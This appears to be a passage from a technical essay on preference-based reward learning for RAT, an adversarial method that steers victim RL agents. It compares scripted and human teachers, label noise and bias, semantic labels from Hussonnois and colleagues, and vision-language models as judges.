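B-Pref's answer is a scripted teacher with adjustable flaws. For segments of $L$ steps, the teacher chooses according to

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_1-G_2)}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{L-t}\, r(s^i_t,a^i_t).$$

Here $r$ is the ground-truth reward and $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the teacher is short-sighted and gives later steps in a segment more weight than earlier ones. Lee and colleagues add one flaw at a time to a perfect teacher to see the effect of each.

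| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the segment with more reward | No flaws |
| Random error | Errs more often when the segments are close | $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistakes | Picks the better segment, then sometimes reverses the answer | 10% of answers |
| Short-sighted | Gives less weight to earlier steps | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Skipping | Declines if both segments are poor | Threshold of 10% |
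| Ties | Says "equal" if the segments are close | Threshold of 10% |

The thresholds are shares of what the agent currently earns in an average segment, so they rise as the agent improves. If the agent earns 600 points in a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step segment is worth 30 points, and a 10% threshold is 3 points. The skipping teacher then skips a pair if both segments earn less than 3 points, and the teacher that allows ties labels a pair equal if the segments differ by less than 3 points.

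Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an older method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with the teachers that never gave a wrong answer, but often did poorly with the two that did, through random error or mistakes. Ties and skipped questions did not have this effect, and on the four-legged robot, the harder walking task, they led to better results than perfect labels.

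A perfect teacher gives more information, but it also names a winner however small the difference, which probably explains that last result. The loss then pushes the two reward sums apart just as hard for a difference of 0.01 as for a difference of 10. For similar clips, an answer of "equal" is closer to the truth, and it pulls the sums together. People's tendency to call similar clips equal may therefore be an advantage over RAT's scripted teacher.

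The random-error results depend on the units of the reward. Suppose one of two 50-step clips earns more at every step, by 2% of the maximum step reward. If step rewards range from 0 to 1, the clips' total rewards differ by 1 point and the teacher picks the wrong clip 27% of the time. If they range from 0 to 10, the totals differ by 10 points and the teacher almost never picks the wrong clip, although a person would find the comparison equally hard in both cases. The same $\beta$ can therefore produce very different error rates on different tasks.

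Choosing pairs about which the reward networks are uncertain may also help less when people are the judges. On the four-legged robot, this method worked better than choosing pairs at random. The teacher that allowed ties answered "equal" more often for the uncertain pairs, which suggests that many were close calls. People would often misjudge close calls that a program gets right.

### What 900 wrong labels would do

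Suppose a judge reverses 10% of answers at random. Among 9,000 labels, about 900 will then be wrong. If the true probability that a judge prefers the first segment is $P$, the recorded labels will favour it with probability

$$P' = 0.9P + 0.1(1-P) = 0.8P + 0.1.$$

A preference of 100% becomes 90%, and an even split stays at 50%. The ranking of the segments doesn't change, so the labels still indicate the same target behaviour, but more weakly.

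A comparison with two equally likely answers gives 1 bit of information if the label is always right, and $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits if it is wrong 10% of the time. So 9,000 labels with that error rate carry at most as much information as about 4,800 correct ones. In RAT's test on Drawer Open, success was 86.7% with 5,000 correct labels and 97.0% with 9,000, so a reasonable first guess is that the errors would lower success by roughly 10 percentage points. The actual loss is probably larger, because this guess assumes that the reward networks use noisy labels as well as possible.

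Wrong labels do the most harm on easy pairs, and Christiano and colleagues reduce that harm by allowing for random answers. Lee and colleagues tried a correction that they present as following that work, and found only marginal gains on a simulated walker with 500 labels from the mistake-prone teacher. But they changed the labels from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05, whereas the 2017 paper describes changing the predicted probability. The two changes have very different effects, as the table shows for a case where the network predicts a gap of 10 and the label contradicts it.

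| Correction | Loss | Push on each step's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| Softened label, as in B-Pref | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Softened prediction, as in the 2017 paper | 3.0 | 0.0008 |

Softening the prediction discounts a surprising label as a likely error, so the network hardly changes, whereas softening the label lets the network change almost as much as it would with no correction. The marginal gains in B-Pref are therefore weak evidence about the 2017 version, which would be easy to add to RAT's loss. Its drawback is that a network that ignores surprising labels will also ignore correct ones when its own confident prediction is wrong.

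#### When the errors all point the same way

More labels can overcome random mistakes, but not a consistent bias. If a judge who errs randomly 10% of the time judges the same pair five separate times, the majority will be wrong only 0.9% of the time.

Suppose an adversary wants a window fully closed. One clip shows the arm closing it completely with jerky movements, which is worth 10 to the adversary, and another shows the arm closing it halfway with smooth movements, which is worth 8. If the judge unconsciously gives smooth movement 3 extra points, the second clip wins by 11 to 10 every time. Collecting 9,000 labels instead of 1,000 only strengthens the reward networks' preference for a half-open window. The intention policy learns to stop halfway, so an attack that steers the victim perfectly could still leave the window half open.

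Short-sightedness resembles this kind of bias but is probably less harmful. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip have 65% of the total weight and the first ten have 1%. If the window closes during the first ten steps and the arm then idles, the judge will give the closing almost no weight. But RAT cuts its segments from different parts of an episode, so in other clips the window closes near the end and counts heavily. Over many pairs, much of the effect evens out. The effect remains when a behaviour always comes early in a clip, for instance because it happens only at the start of an episode.

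A tester can estimate random error without a ground-truth reward by having some comparisons judged twice. If two judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so an observed agreement rate of 82% is compatible with that accuracy. Agreement can't reveal a shared bias, though, since two judges who both favour smooth movement may agree on everything.

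### What happened with real judges?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made the most direct comparison between labels from people and labels from a program. On simulated robot tasks, they compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from a program. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often gave about the same results as 40% fewer program labels. The researchers suggest that the shortfall came from mistakes, disagreements between contractors who labelled the same run, and the irregular pace of the labelling.

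If the same ratios held for RAT, a target behaviour that needed 9,000 scripted labels would need 9,000 to 18,000 human labels. This is at most a rough guide, because none of these agents had to steer a victim.

People also beat the program on two tasks that are more interesting for an adversary. For a four-legged robot, the researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to help it learn. In Enduro, a racing game, a randomly exploring agent rarely passes another car, so the game's score seldom gave it anything to learn from. The judges favoured any progress towards passing, and the agent did better than one trained on the score. In both cases people provided useful guidance that the coded reward expressed poorly or left out. Some of their helpful answers would count as errors if compared with a scripted teacher's.

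The contractors began with a one- or two-sentence description of each task. An adversary that hires judges must also describe its target to them, so words convey part of the target before anyone compares clips. If the adversary judges the clips itself, it can skip this step but can't share the work.

Later robot-arm experiments are also somewhat encouraging, because policies trained on Kim and colleagues' own labels did nearly as well as those trained on the ground-truth reward. These researchers knew the tasks well, however, and ordinary judges can be harder to predict. In a study by Knox and colleagues, summed reward, which RAT's scripted teacher uses, predicted online workers' choices only slightly better than guessing.

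Larger sets of human labels now exist. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) built a labelling platform, collected crowd-sourced judgements on a large scale, and released them as datasets for training agents from fixed recordings. Its large experiments used only comparisons, although the platform supports other kinds of feedback. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a deep analysis of human irrationality. Such an analysis would matter more to an adversary than the number of labels, because it could show whether people's errors are mostly scattered or mostly lean in one direction.

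### Naming a behaviour instead of comparing clips

A judge can also watch one clip and say what it shows. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, call this semantic labelling. Their agent has no single task and tries to learn a varied set of behaviours. The judge puts each segment into a category, such as running or a backflip, or marks it as irrelevant. A network then learns a score $q(c \mid s,a)$ for each category $c$ at each step, and predicts the label from the summed scores:

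$$p(c \mid \sigma) = \frac{e^{\sum_t q(c \mid s_t,a_t)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\sum_t q(c' \mid s_t,a_t)}}.$$

This is close to the Bradley-Terry model, except that categories compete for one segment instead of two segments competing for one judge's preference.

Semantic labels are most useful when there are many behaviours to learn. Suppose half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest are divided evenly between the wanted behaviours. A semantic label then identifies a wanted behaviour half the time, however many there are. By Hussonnois and colleagues' definition, a comparison about one chosen behaviour is informative if exactly one of the two clips shows it. This happens in 22% of pairs when there are four wanted behaviours and 6% when there are sixteen. (Their proof counts only one order of the clips, which gives half these figures.) In a two-dimensional navigation task, the comparison-based method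 covered the wanted areas noticeably worse once there were four or more of them, while semantic labels continued to work.

Semantic labels lose their advantage over comparisons when there is only one target, as is usual for an adversary. If 1% of segments show the target, 1% of semantic labels will identify it, but about 2% of pairs will include it. A judge comparing two clips can also reward partial progress by choosing the one where the arm gets nearer to the window, whereas a judge giving semantic labels would mark both as irrelevant. Hussonnois and colleagues agree that semantic labels aren't needed when only one behaviour is relevant.

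Here too, choosing segments at random wastes labels when the wanted behaviours are rare. With random selection, only 15% of the labels for the four-legged robot identified a wanted behaviour, and only 2% for a one-legged hopper. The researchers therefore used the network to predict each segment's category first, discarded the segments predicted to be irrelevant, and divided the questions evenly between the remaining categories. More than half of the labels then identified wanted behaviours on every robot. Because the filter relies on the network's predictions, it could discard the first examples of a behaviour that the network doesn't yet recognise.

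#### A small test with people

Most of these experiments used simulated labels, but in one the authors gave 400 labels over 12 sessions, which took about 20 minutes. They sorted still images of paths in the navigation task into four categories or "irrelevant". The agent learned a set of behaviours that looked much like the set from simulated labels, even though the human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time.

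That figure is not a human error rate, because the simulated labels are themselves partly random. If the simulator accepts a path as relevant with probability 0.8, two separate labels from it will disagree 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$). Hussonnois and colleagues think a more important cause of disagreement was that the simulator rejected paths that ended just outside a target area, while the human judges often accepted them. Whether those judges were wrong depends on what they wanted. If a near miss is good enough for the adversary, the simulator's boundary is too strict.

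The researchers also simulated flawed judges. Giving too much weight to either the start or the end of a segment reduced performance by similar amounts, possibly because the segments were only 25 steps long. Performance fell somewhat when 10% of the labels were wrong and much more when over 50% were. All the agents improved after further training, but that training used each task's true reward, which an adversary doesn't have if the target behaviour hasn't been written in code.

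#### Using a category as the adversary's target

RAT could in principle train its intention policy on a category such as "limping". In Hussonnois and colleagues' method, the reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the wanted category. If the score is 2 for limping and 0 for both running and irrelevant behaviour, the probability of limping is 0.79 and the reward is −0.24.

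Such a reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it can never be above zero. In simulations where a fall ends the episode, the robot could therefore learn to fall over early.

### Can a vision-language model be the judge?

A vision-language model is a neural network that works with images and text. It can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and unlike a scripted teacher, it doesn't need a coded reward. In RL-VLM-F (2024), Wang and co-authors gave such a model a written goal and pairs of images from the agent's experience, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They then trained a reward model on the answers.

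For an adversary, the hard part becomes writing the prompt rather than the code. "The window is closed" is easy to write and to check in a picture. A limp is harder, because a single picture can't show that a robot spends less time on one leg, so the model would need several frames or a video. If the adversary can't describe the movement, the model can't judge it, but a person could still recognise it.

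A model's mistakes may also be more consistent than a person's. If it misreads a drawer's position from one camera angle, it will probably do so in every clip from that angle, and asking again won't help. A tester could check for this by having a person judge a random sample of the model's pairs. With 500 pairs and 90% agreement, the agreement rate would be uncertain by about 2.6 percentage points either way, and the check would take a person less than an hour. The tester should also look at which pairs the person and the model disagree on, because 50 disagreements that all involve the same camera angle would be much more worrying than 50 scattered ones.

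### Where comparisons earn their cost

Human comparisons are most useful for behaviours that are easy to recognise but hard to code or describe. The examples on RAT's project website vary in how hard they are to code. A few lines of code could reward a walker for standing on one foot or lifting a leg, because the simulator records the height of each foot. A one-legged dance is harder to code because the designer would have to decide how fast the walker should move, how much it should sway, and when a hop counts as dancing rather than a failed step. A person watching two clips can consider all of this at once.

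Because the judge's taste is the target, the judge cannot be wrong about the dance in the way that a scripted teacher can be wrong about a window. But a judge's taste may change after they see what the walker can do, and a second judge may have a different dance in mind. Mixing their labels could produce a reward that suits neither. An adversary with an unusual target would do better to rely on one judge, or to have several judges discuss a few dozen clips before they label separately.

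A safety engineer with only a vague fear could combine the two kinds of label. The interface that Hussonnois and colleagues built lets judges add new categories while they watch, up to a set limit. An engineer might first watch single clips of a robot arm and mark any that look threatening, without having defined "threatening" beforehand. The engineer would then compare the marked clips to identify the worst-looking movements, and RAT could learn its target from those comparisons. Nobody has tested this combination in an attack, but it would spare the engineer from comparing thousands of clips in which the arm does nothing alarming.
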